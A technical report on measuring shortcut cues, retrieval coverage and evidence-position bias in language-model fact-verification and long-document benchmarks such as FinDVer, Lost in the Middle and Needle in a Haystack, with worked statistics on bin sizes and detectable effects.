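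Zhao and colleagues chose filings from early 2024 because most models available at the time had been trained on older text. That protection weakens with each new generation of models. It was also incomplete from the start, because a company's annual report usually repeats figures from the year before. A model's training data could therefore include the pump maker's 2024 spending from an earlier report, but the model would still need the 2025 figure to verify the claim about growth.

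### What the wording gives away

A claim's wording can contain clues to its label. To check, researchers train a classifier on claims and labels without the evidence. If it does better than guessing on new claims, it has probably learned patterns in the wording, although a pretrained model may also use information from its pretraining.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on FEVER, the best-known case, a classifier that saw only the claims reached 79.1 percent accuracy in choosing between two labels, compared with 92.2 percent with evidence. The paper attributes the claim-only result to shortcuts that annotators took when writing the claims. On HoVer, the corresponding scores were 63.7 and 81.2 percent, according to *HoVer* (2020).

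In other datasets, the claim alone reveals much less about its label. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a claim-only classifier scored 58 percent, compared with 56 percent for always choosing the most common label. In *TabFact* (2019), which has claims about Wikipedia tables, the score was 50.5 percent, about the same as guessing. TabFact's annotators rewrote true claims to make false ones, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their method. Annotators can therefore alter true claims without leaving clues, but neither version of the FinDVer paper reports a claim-only test, so how well its annotators avoided them is unknown. GPT-4o also proofread and refined every claim, which could have removed clues or added new ones.

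A claim-only test of FinDVer would take little compute, since the model would read a sentence or two instead of a 40,000-word filing. It would detect claims that the model can settle from prior knowledge as well as from clues in the wording. A model tested without training on FinDVer cannot learn the habits of FinDVer's annotators, but it may have learned similar patterns from other data.

Pairing each claim with evidence that supports it and evidence that does not makes the claim's wording useless for guessing the label. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) did this for FEVER, and models trained on the original data did worse on the new pairs. SciClaimEval creates such pairs by altering tables and figures. But in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), Ho, Wu and colleagues found that the six best systems in a competition on this data had exploited the pairing,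 typically by comparing the two versions of the evidence and giving them opposite labels. The top two judged both versions correctly for 98.1 percent of claims, while the best system that judged each version separately did so for 73.8 percent.

Even a model that reads the evidence may not need all of it. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) note that false claims in SciVer and similar benchmarks usually change one prominent detail, so checking that detail is enough. They wrote harder false claims in which the most prominent detail was correct and a less obvious one was wrong. On SciVer, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3 percent of the ordinary false claims but only 60.6 percent of the harder ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 92.5 to 87.7 percent.

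In SciVer, the detail changed to make a claim false may concern a paragraph that the annotator found outside the randomly sampled passages. A model can then refute the claim without using the sampled chart.

A model that answers "refuted" whenever it fails to find support will also get most false claims right, wherever the evidence is. GPT-5.4 showed a tendency to reject claims in the same experiment, accepting only 55.9 percent of SciVer's true claims.

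### What FinDVer's retrieval results can rule out

In their preprint, Zhao and colleagues tested four models with passages from three search methods: BM25, Contriever, and OpenAI's text embeddings. They also gave the models exactly the evidence annotators had listed. The results below are for the 700 testmini claims in the preprint's version of FinDVer.

| Passages given to the model | Share of listed evidence | Accuracy of the four models |
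|---|---|---|
| Contriever, 3 passages | 11.6% | 58.1–60.1% |
| Contriever, 10 passages | 28.2% | 65.6–70.1% |
| BM25, 5 passages | 38.6% | 71.6–73.1% |
| OpenAI, 5 passages | 41.8% | 69.4–71.6% |
| BM25, 10 passages | 46.4% | 73.4–78.1% |
| OpenAI, 10 passages | 51.7% | 74.8–75.7% |
| Listed evidence only | 100% | 81.6–83.7% |

With 11.6 percent of the listed evidence, the models averaged 59.6 percent accuracy. If half the claims are true and a model guesses whenever it cannot settle a claim, the share s that it settled is given by s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.596, so s is about 19 percent. This includes claims the models settled using the evidence they received, so they probably settled fewer from prior knowledge and wording alone. Most of FinDVer's claims evidently required something from the filing, at least for these models from 2024.

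The 19 percent is a rough ceiling because the preprint does not give the balance of labels in testmini. The prompt also told the models to judge the claim by the report, so a model that knew a fact might still have answered "refuted" when the passages did not contain it. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on AVeriTeC with poor passages than with none. If the same happened here, a claim-only test might give a higher score than 59.6 percent.

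The results tell us even less about copies of the evidence. The share of evidence retrieved includes only passages that annotators listed, so an unlisted passage that repeats the right figure counts as irrelevant. The models may have relied on such copies to settle some claims with Contriever's three passages. The rest of the filing, which the models would see only in the long-context setting, could contain many more.

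One pattern in the results is consistent with unlisted copies. BM25 retrieved less of the listed evidence than OpenAI's method at every number of passages, yet it led to higher accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. BM25 favors passages that share exact words with the claim, and a copy of the evidence often would. But the accuracy differences were at most 3.7 points, and BM25 may simply have been better at finding the most important piece of evidence.

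Accuracy also rose faster than the share of evidence retrieved. With about half of the listed evidence, the models made two thirds of the improvement between the first and last rows. If every listed piece were necessary, one would expect accuracy to rise more slowly than the share of evidence, because a claim with three pieces of evidence would stay unsettled until the search found all three. Some pieces probably repeat each other, and a single piece may be enough to refute a false claim. The search methods may also find the most useful pieces first.

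A direct test would be to delete the listed evidence from each filing and give the model the rest. If the model still did clearly better than with the claim alone, it must be using passages that the annotators had not listed. The true claims would be the most informative, because a model that finds no support is likely to answer "refuted", which is the correct answer for false claims even when the model has no evidence against them.

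## How is the effect of evidence position on a model measured?

An experimenter can move the same evidence to different places in a model's input and see whether accuracy changes. The experimenter can instead leave the evidence in its original place and compare accuracy on claims whose evidence comes early, in the middle or late, but this method is much less sensitive. A benchmark written from randomly sampled passages, like FinDVer, supports only the second method unless someone rearranges its documents.

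### Moving the answer through a stack of documents

The best-known experiment with moved evidence is *Lost in the Middle*. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a paragraph of Wikipedia. For each question, they gave a model the passage with the answer, called the gold document, and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were passages that a search system rated as relevant but that did not contain the answer. The passages were short, so a stack of 20 averaged only about 2,900 tokens. They then moved the gold document within the stack and kept the question and the distractors the same.

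With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8 percent of the questions correctly when the gold document came first, 53.8 percent when it came tenth and 63.2 percent when it came last. Given only the gold document, it answered 88.3 percent correctly. With no documents, it answered 56.1 percent correctly from memory, slightly more than when the gold document came tenth. The prompt may partly explain this result. It instructed the model to use only the search results, so a model that overlooked the gold document might not have given an answer it could have produced from memory.

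Liu and colleagues also tested explanations other than position. The distractors had appeared in order of relevance, as search results usually do, so the model might have learned to favor whatever came first. Shuffling the distractors and stating in the prompt that their order was random made the curve slightly flatter but did not change its shape. The dip remained when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, which are easier to rule out.

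In a simpler test, the model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, which carry almost no meaning, and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-input version scored only 45.6 percent when the requested pair was at its worst position. Stating the request before the pairs as well as after them raised that score to 100 percent. The same change did little to improve answers to questions about documents, so the effect of position on a lookup test is a poor guide to its effect on a reading test.

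### Primacy, recency and the largest gap

Primacy and recency compare accuracy at the start and at the end with accuracy in the middle. Another common summary of a position curve is the largest gap, which Li and colleagues use. It is the accuracy at the best position minus the accuracy at the worst. For four of the models in *Lost in the Middle*, with 20 documents and the tenth place as the middle, the three measures come out as follows:

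| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Primacy | Recency | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 | 9.4 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 13.3 | −0.3 | 16.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

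The largest gap does not show where a model is weak. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct have almost the same gap, but Claude-1.3 does about equally well at the beginning and the end, while MPT-30B-Instruct does best at the end. The gap also can't be negative, so random variation tends to make it look larger. Primacy and recency compare positions chosen in advance, and they average zero for a model with no position bias.

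A gap is easier to judge when compared with the total benefit of having the evidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32.2 points higher with only the gold document than with no documents, so its gap of 22.0 points is about two thirds of the benefit. For Claude-1.3, the gap is 15 percent of the benefit. The position sensitivity index expresses the gap as a share of the best score, but it can mislead when scores are low. A 10-point gap gives an index of 0.13 when the best score is 75 percent, but 0.48 when the best score is 21 percent.

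Primacy and recency suit curves that dip in the middle, but not all curves do. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start, which makes primacy negative. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the dip fades once the input fills more than half of a model's context window, leaving an advantage for evidence near the end. A position curve measured at one input length may therefore not hold at another.

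### Planting a sentence in a long text

In November 2023, Greg Kamradt ran a test on much longer inputs, and the code is now available as *Needle In A Haystack*. The tester inserts an unrelated statement (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. Repeating this for many needle depths and text lengths produces a grid of scores.

Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show GPT-4's results for 15 statement positions and 15 input lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the longer inputs, the model began to miss statements placed 10 to 50 percent of the way through. Each of the 225 cells in the grid apparently has only one or two trials, so the result in any single cell is weak evidence. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a version in the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, also defaults to 15 lengths and 15 positions, with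 one run of each combination.

Kamradt tested Claude 2.1 at 35 lengths and 35 depths, with the depths concentrated near the ends of the text. Twenty of the depths are in the first or last tenth of the text, and only seven are in the middle half. This spacing shows the ends in fine detail, but an average over all the depths would have its own evidence-location skew, because the middle half would get a fifth of the weight instead of half.

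A planted sentence has an advantage over natural evidence because the tester can make sure that the model could not have learned the answer in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used a new passphrase of five random characters for each trial, placed inside text from old books.

However, the test has become too easy for strong models. *HISA* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieves the statement almost perfectly at every depth in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. A model that scores close to 100 percent at every depth has a flat curve even if it would struggle with harder evidence in the middle. Retrieving one odd sentence is also much simpler than verifying the marine-division claim, which requires finding two figures in a table and calculating a percentage from them.

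### Ten prompts for every question

In October 2026, Behera and colleagues published a more careful version of the *Lost in the Middle* experiment. For each question, they wrote ten prompts of equal length, each with the same nine distractors and the gold document, which contains the evidence, in a different position. An eleventh prompt left out the gold document, and accuracy on it is the floor, the score a model can reach without the evidence. A twelfth contained only the gold document, and accuracy on it is the ceiling. With 800 questions, each model gave 9,600 answers.

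They compared a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with two state-space models. A Transformer can refer directly to any earlier word while it processes a text. A state-space model reads in order and carries forward a running summary. The three models are similar in size, with about 2.8 billion parameters, and their primacy and recency below are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

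| Model | Floor | Ceiling | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia) | 9.1% | 64.0% | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) |
| State-space (Mamba) | 11.5% | 61.5% | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | 7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) |
| State-space (Mamba-2) | 12.8% | 61.9% | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | 10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) |

All three models did better with evidence at the end than in the middle, but only the Transformer also benefited from evidence at the start. The running summary could explain this difference, since early evidence has to stay in it while the model reads the rest of the document. But the models also differ in their number of layers and in how they represent word order, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

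Behera and colleagues used a bootstrap to get the confidence intervals. They drew 800 questions at random from the original 800, with repeats allowed, and recalculated primacy and recency. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Each question they drew kept its answers at all ten positions. A hard question tends to be hard wherever the gold document is, and resampling the answers as if they came from 8,000 separate questions would lose that connection and make the differences between positions look less certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because the paraphrases of one question are not independent.

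The floor and ceiling help identify curves that are flat for reasons other than the model using evidence equally well at every position. The smallest Transformer that Behera and colleagues tested answered only 0.9 percent of the questions when given the gold document alone, so it had almost no accuracy to lose when that document was in the middle. At the other extreme, both state-space models scored 100 percent at every depth on a short planted-sentence test.

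Several further checks used 200 of the questions. Moving a sham gold document produced a primacy effect of only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Changing the order of the distractors changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points. On the identifier test, where a large effect was expected, the procedure detected a 38-point advantage for the edges over the middle.

Changes to the prompt had effects as large as the differences between the models. Stating the question before the documents as well as after them raised a state-space model's primacy from 0.0 to 10.3 points. A model that reads in order may retain early evidence better when the question comes first. Stating the question only before the documents cut recency from 7.0 points to 1.0. Another template nearly removed the Transformer's primacy, as described earlier. These comparisons used small samples, and some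 changed several things about the prompt at once, but they justify testing more than one prompt before attributing a curve to a model.

In the same paper, a pure state-space model had a primacy of 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero, and a hybrid with some Transformer-style layers had a primacy of 2.7 points, with an interval that did not. The difference between the two was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.4, so the models may have the same primacy. Concluding from the two separate intervals that only the hybrid favors the start would be a common mistake in comparing models.

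Bernardelle and colleagues applied the same approach to claim verification. They placed each claim's evidence at 11 depths in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, with total lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75 percent on ClimateFEVER from the claims alone, but only 33 to 44 percent, depending on length, when the evidence was 80 percent of the way through the text. About 72 percent of those claims are false, so the model was probably accepting most claims, true or not. With only two labels, a shift towards one can look like a failure to read the middle, so testers should report accuracy on true and false claims separately.

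### Leaving the evidence in place

In the second design, the tester groups a benchmark's claims by the relative position of their evidence and compares accuracy between the groups. *DocScope* includes such an analysis, with questions about 273 complete PDF documents averaging 51 pages. Unlike a stack of unrelated passages, these documents keep their headings, cross-references and usual order.

But the bins contain different claims. Suppose a model verifies 85 percent of claims that rest on prose and 70 percent of claims that rest on tables, wherever they are in the filing. The pump maker's filing opens with a description of the business and ends with tables and notes, so 80 percent of the claims from the first third might rest on prose, but only 20 percent of those from the last. The model's accuracy would then fall from 82 percent in the first third to 73 percent in the last, even though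 position had no effect on it.

Random sampling does not separate the effect of position from the effect of content, because the notes to the accounts stay at the back of the filing. To separate them, a test would have to put the same passages in different places.

A tester can reduce the problem by comparing table claims only with table claims, and calculations only with calculations. Some difference will probably remain, because a summary table near the front of a filing is often easier to read than a tax table in the notes. Each split also leaves fewer claims in every bin.

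Document length causes a similar problem, because longer documents tend to be harder wherever the evidence is. Bernardelle and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as they added filler, even though the evidence stayed the same. *VELD-QA* (2026) reports that, in natural documents of up to 20 pages, page search placed 88.2 percent of the necessary pages in its top three results, and that this share fell steadily for longer documents.

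If late evidence comes disproportionately from long documents, accuracy in the last bin can be lower for that reason alone. Suppose a model verifies 85 percent of claims about short filings and 70 percent of claims about long ones, at every position. If short filings supply 70 percent of the claims in the first bin but only 40 percent in the last, accuracy falls from 80.5 percent in the first bin to 76 percent in the last. Measuring position in words instead of as a fraction of the document would increase this distortion. The filings in FinDVer have a median length of just under 40,000 words, according to the preprint by Zhao and colleagues, and the longest have about 70,000. A bin for evidence after word 60,000 would therefore contain only claims about the longest filings.

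PosIR, by Zeng and colleagues, deals with this confound by grouping documents by length. Its four groups hold documents of up to 512, 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 tokens, so length can explain little of the difference between early and late bins in the same group. Comparing the groups also shows whether position matters more in longer documents. The average position sensitivity index of ten search models rose from 0.18 in the shortest group to 0.41 in the longest, but scores also fell as documents got longer, which tends to raise the index.

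Results can also look like position bias when a document is too long for the model's input. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a small model with a 512-token window on documents of about 1,300 tokens. Accuracy was only 26.6 percent when the evidence was at the end, because the model never received that part of the document.

### How large a gap chance produces

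Even without confounds, accuracy varies between bins by chance. If FinDVer's testmini set is split into ten bins of 60 claims, a model that is 75 percent accurate at every position has a standard error of 5.6 points in each bin, which gives the 11-point margin of error calculated earlier. The highest and lowest of ten independent, roughly normal results are about 3.08 standard errors apart on average, so this model would show an average gap of about 17 points between its best and worst bins.

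Wider bins reduce this gap, at the cost of a less detailed curve:

| Number of bins | Claims per bin | Standard error | Average gap by chance | Gap exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 5.6 points | 17 points | 25 points |
| 5 | 120 | 4.0 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 150 | 3.5 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| 3 | 200 | 3.1 points | 5 points | 10 points |

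With ten bins, the accuracies could range from 66 to 83 percent without any position bias, and a reader could easily see a pattern in a chart of them. If the claims were also grouped by length, three length groups with three positions each would leave about 67 claims per cell, almost as few as with ten bins. PosIR can use 20 bins in each of four length groups because its 42,015 English queries average 525 per cell.

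### What 600 claims can and cannot detect

A planned comparison is more sensitive than a search for the largest gap. To test whether accuracy is lower for evidence in the middle of a document, a tester could compare the 400 claims from the first and last thirds with the 200 from the middle third. At 75 percent accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 3.75 points. By a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, or 10.5 points here.

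FinDVer's testmini could therefore reveal a dip as deep as GPT-3.5-Turbo's in *Lost in the Middle*, where the model's average score at the two ends was 15.7 points higher than its score in the middle. It could not reliably detect gaps of two or three points, the size that Li and colleagues report for several large models in English. A true difference of 2.5 points would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. Giving models the whole filing for all 2,100 claims would lower the smallest detectable effect to 5.6 points, but Zhao and colleagues withhold the evidence annotations for the larger set.

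These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every claim belongs to a single bin. If a claim has three pieces of evidence whose positions are independent, all three fall in the same third of the filing only one time in nine.

Moving the evidence is more sensitive because it uses every claim at every position and compares each claim with itself. Suppose a tester runs all 600 claims with the evidence at the front and again with it in the middle. The model gets 10 percent of the claims right only when the evidence is at the front, and 5 percent right only when it is in the middle. The other 85 percent have the same result both times, so however hard or easy they are, they add almost no noise to the comparison. The difference is 5 points, and its standard error is

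√((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 600) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points, so the effect is clear. If the evidence stays in place, with 200 claims in each third, a difference between 80 and 75 percent has a standard error of 4.2 points and could easily be chance. Matching the precision of the moved evidence would take about 4,200 claims. Even then, the claims in the two thirds would differ in content.

The largest accuracy gap between positions tends to overstate position bias in this design too. Li and colleagues tested 500 questions per language at five positions. If a tenth of a model's answers changed between any two positions for reasons unrelated to position bias, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy would still average about 2.3 points. Some of the smallest gaps they report may reflect only this unrelated variation.

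Some answers change because a model's output is partly random. Zhao and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, so the same prompt could produce different labels on different runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behavior under study. He recommends averaging several answers to each question instead. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

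Moving the evidence requires no new claims, but it takes more computing. Testing 600 claims at ten positions takes 6,000 runs. At about 53,000 tokens per filing, that is roughly 320 million tokens.

Moving evidence without damaging the document is harder. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), a study of search models, placed the same evidence sentence at either the start or the end of a document. This works for a sentence that makes sense on its own, but moving the pump maker's table might separate it from its heading or the note that its figures are in millions. A safer method is to keep the table with its notes and move unrelated sections from before it to after it. Moving 20,000 words this way would shift the table from word 31,000 to word 11,000, and its relative position from 0.775 to 0.275.

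The tester would also have to move or delete any copies of the same figures elsewhere in the filing. The tester could measure the floor by running each filing without its listed evidence, which is also the test suggested earlier for finding unlisted copies.

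## How large are position effects in recent models?

On short question-answering tests in English, the accuracy of large recent models differs by only two or three points between the best and worst positions for the evidence. Much larger gaps still occur in claim verification, at least for openly available models from 2024 and 2025, and in summaries of very long inputs.

### Question answering with 20 documents

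Li and colleagues repeated the *Lost in the Middle* experiment with eight newer models. They range from the small Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Each question came with 20 documents, with the gold document in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. The 19 distractors came at random from the same dataset. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points, with reasoning modes switched off:

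| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a gap of 22.0 points in 2023, about ten times GPT-5.2's gap in English. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test. The distractors in 2023 were search results for the same question, which are harder to rule out than random passages.

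Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but most of the improvement is among the smaller models. The average gap over the four languages falls from 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 4.1 for Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4, which has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, also averages 4.1.

Many of the English gaps are no larger than chance would produce. With 500 questions per language and a tenth of the answers changing for reasons unrelated to position bias, chance would produce an average gap of about 2.3 points, as estimated earlier, and a gap above 3.9 points only one time in 20. Without Qwen3-1.7B, the English gaps average 2.5 points, which is consistent with no position effect. Across all four languages, however, 12 of the 32 gaps exceed 3.9 points, while chance would produce one or two. Six of the 12 are in Arabic.

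This estimate assumes that a tenth of the answers changed, because Li and colleagues do not report the actual share. If only a twentieth changed, chance would produce an average gap of 1.6 points, and the English results would look more like a real effect. The number of questions is also uncertain. With 500 questions marked right or wrong, accuracy moves in steps of 0.2 points, so a gap of 2.1 points should not be possible.

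The shape of the curves is better evidence than any single gap. Most of the models did better with the gold document near either end than in the middle, and random variation would not usually produce the same shape across models. But the models all answered the same questions, so quirks of that sample may explain some of the similarity.

Even if GPT-5.2's 2.1-point English gap is real, skewed evidence locations would have little effect on its score. The invented benchmark has 55 percent of its evidence in the first quarter, so evening it out means moving 30 percent of the claims. That could change GPT-5.2's score by at most 0.30 × 2.1 = 0.6 points.

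Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with their reasoning modes on, and accuracy became more even across positions. They describe such models as "nearly immune" to position bias. To find out why, they examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 cases and did not cite the most relevant document in 18. The other 22 had no clear explanation. Reasoning therefore seems to help partly by making the model compare documents before it answers. But the sample includes only questions where reasoning helped, so it does not show how often reasoning made answers worse.

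### Claim verification with moved evidence

Bernardelle and colleagues found much larger effects when they placed the evidence for a claim at different positions in unrelated text. Each cell in the table gives a model's lowest and highest accuracy on their 4,000 FEVEROUS claims across four input lengths, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Very start | 10% in | Middle | 90% in | Very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
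| Llama-3.1-8B | 56–70% | 50–57% | 46–53% | 48–59% | 55–67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69–75% | 52–65% | 52–63% | 54–65% | 67–76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80–84% | 74–83% | 76–83% | 78–83% | 70–81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83–84% | 81–82% | 71–83% | 71–82% | 79–82% |

With 4,000 claims, the standard error of each accuracy is below one point, so chance cannot explain the larger gaps.

For the two smallest models in the table, most of the drop comes within the first tenth of the text. Qwen2.5-7B did about as badly with evidence 10 percent of the way in as with evidence in the middle. Its curve is closer to a flat line with a spike at each end than to a U. Real filings have very little evidence in the first or last few lines, so a skewed benchmark would raise this model's score by less than the gap between the edges and the middle suggests.

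The position of the evidence affected Llama-3.1-70B's score much more when the input was longer. At 2,048 tokens, it scored 84 percent with evidence at the start, 83 percent in the middle and 82 percent at the end. At 8,192 tokens, it scored at least 83 percent with evidence at the start, but only 71 percent in the middle and 64 percent when the evidence was 70 percent of the way through.

At the longer length, the distribution of evidence would clearly affect this model's score. The model scored 82, 75, 67 and 70 percent with evidence at depths of 10, 40, 60 and 80 percent, which can roughly represent the four quarters of a document. It would score about 77.2 percent on a benchmark with 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent of its evidence in those quarters, and 73.5 percent on one with evidence spread evenly. At 2,048 tokens, the same change would move its score by less than a point.

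The drop in scores when evidence is in the middle does not always grow with input length. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 80 percent with evidence at the start and 55 percent with evidence in the middle. At 16,384 tokens, it scored 79 and 69 percent. Qwen3-32B also did unusually badly at 4,096 tokens. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that how these models distribute attention, or how they were trained, may interact with particular lengths, but they did not test this.

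As on ClimateFEVER, some of the low scores probably reflect a shift towards predicting one label. With evidence in the middle of 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52 percent on FEVEROUS, ten points lower than when it was given only the claims.

### Questions about whole documents

*DocScope* leaves the evidence in its original place, in documents that average about 24,600 tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.9 percent of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 76.0 percent and GPT-5.4 62.7 percent. All three models came out between February and April 2026.

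In *DocScope*, accuracy fell as the evidence pages got farther apart and as the evidence split into more separate clusters. *DocScope* concludes that distance matters more than position, partly because accuracy showed no clear trend by average position. But a curve with a dip in the middle also has no overall upward or downward trend. The 397 questions that need only one page would allow a cleaner test, but at 75 percent accuracy, comparing the middle third of the documents with the rest would reliably reveal only a dip of about 13 points or more.

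In another experiment, the models received only the pages that contained the evidence, so they did not have to find it in the full document. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 11.6 points for the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. Removing the other pages removes most of the effects of position, distance and length together, so these gains suggest a rough upper limit on the average accuracy lost to position alone. However, an average loss of 4.1 points could still mean a loss of 16 points in one quarter of the document and none elsewhere.

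Giving the models the pages raised accuracy, and adding the relevant facts in writing raised it further, to 92.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models had more trouble reading the evidence correctly than finding the right page.

Evidence about much longer documents comes from older models. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, two Claude models and two open models on 2,305 questions about 89 novels averaging more than 200,000 tokens. Accuracy varied fairly little with the evidence's relative position in the book, but it fell when the evidence was more than 100,000 tokens in.

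The even curve combined two patterns. In novels of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 and the open models did worst when the evidence was in the middle. In longer novels, accuracy generally declined towards the end. Part of that decline occurred because the researchers cut off the end of any novel that exceeded a model's input limit. GPT-4's limit was 128,000 tokens, so it never received the last third of a 200,000-token novel.

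### Search models

The size of the effect varies widely among search models. The table shows six of the ten models that Zeng and colleagues tested on PosIR. The score, out of 100, measures how highly a model ranks the right document. The index is the position sensitivity index, which is 0 when position makes no difference. "Short" documents have up to 512 tokens, and "long" documents have about 1,500 to 2,000.

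| Search model | Score, short | Score, long | Index, short | Index, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inf-retriever-v1 | 74.7 | 54.7 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 75.8 | 52.3 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.7 | 53.9 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 62.9 | 43.3 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 61.3 | 32.0 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 70.5 | 16.3 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

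The index compares the best and worst of 20 bins, so it is above zero even for an unbiased model. With about 525 queries per bin and a score near 70, chance alone would produce an index of roughly 0.09. Much of the best models' apparent sensitivity on short documents could therefore be noise, but the last three models' values on long documents are far too high for chance to explain.

Most of the models favored the beginning of a document, while NV-Embed-v2 favored the end. Zeng and colleagues link NV-Embed-v2's collapse on long documents to its training on short, mostly English inputs. They found no clear relationship between the index and a model's size or design, although the larger model in the Qwen3 family was less sensitive to position.

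The results for short documents apply to FinDVer's search step, which handles single paragraphs and tables. The larger effects would apply to a system that cut the pump maker's filing into 2,000-token sections.

### Summaries

Unlike claim verification, which requires a model to look for particular evidence, summarization lets the model select what to include. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) examined whether the input supported the statements in model-written summaries. They matched each summary sentence to the document or section that best supported it. In four of six datasets, sentences about the middle of the input were generally less faithful than sentences about the beginning or end.

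They then had GPT-4o summarize the same material with the most important documents in different places. The scores are percentages:

| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific papers) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
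| SummHay (conversations and news) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

For ArXiv and PubMed, scores were slightly higher for the middle position than for the other two, even though summaries of these papers had shown a dip for middle sections when the sections were in their original order. The dip may therefore come partly from the content of those sections, such as technical methods that are hard to summarize.

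SummHay has by far the longest inputs, with 100 documents totaling about 88,000 words, more than twice the length of the pump maker's filing. Moving the important documents from the front to the back raised faithfulness by 21.9 points. Wan and colleagues attribute this to models shifting their focus towards the end of very long inputs.

Checking whether a summary is faithful is a form of claim verification, and GPT-4o's accuracy at it also varied with the order of the documents. Reordering them changed its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) by at most 2.4 to 7.8 points, depending on the dataset. The 7.8-point change was on a set of only 90 summaries, so it could easily be chance. On the largest set, with 377 summaries, the change was at most 2.4 points.

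Models also quote unevenly from long documents. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) had models answer queries about long documents and quote supporting passages. The models quoted less from the middle, and GPT-4o mini's quotations clustered near the start. The reference summaries drew evenly on all parts of the documents in three of the four datasets, so the documents themselves do not explain the pattern.

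Training on documents with shuffled sections made some models' quotations more evenly spread. However, Llama 3.1 8B copied only 54.5 percent of its quotations exactly after this training, compared with 78.4 percent after training on the same documents in their normal order.

### Why the results differ

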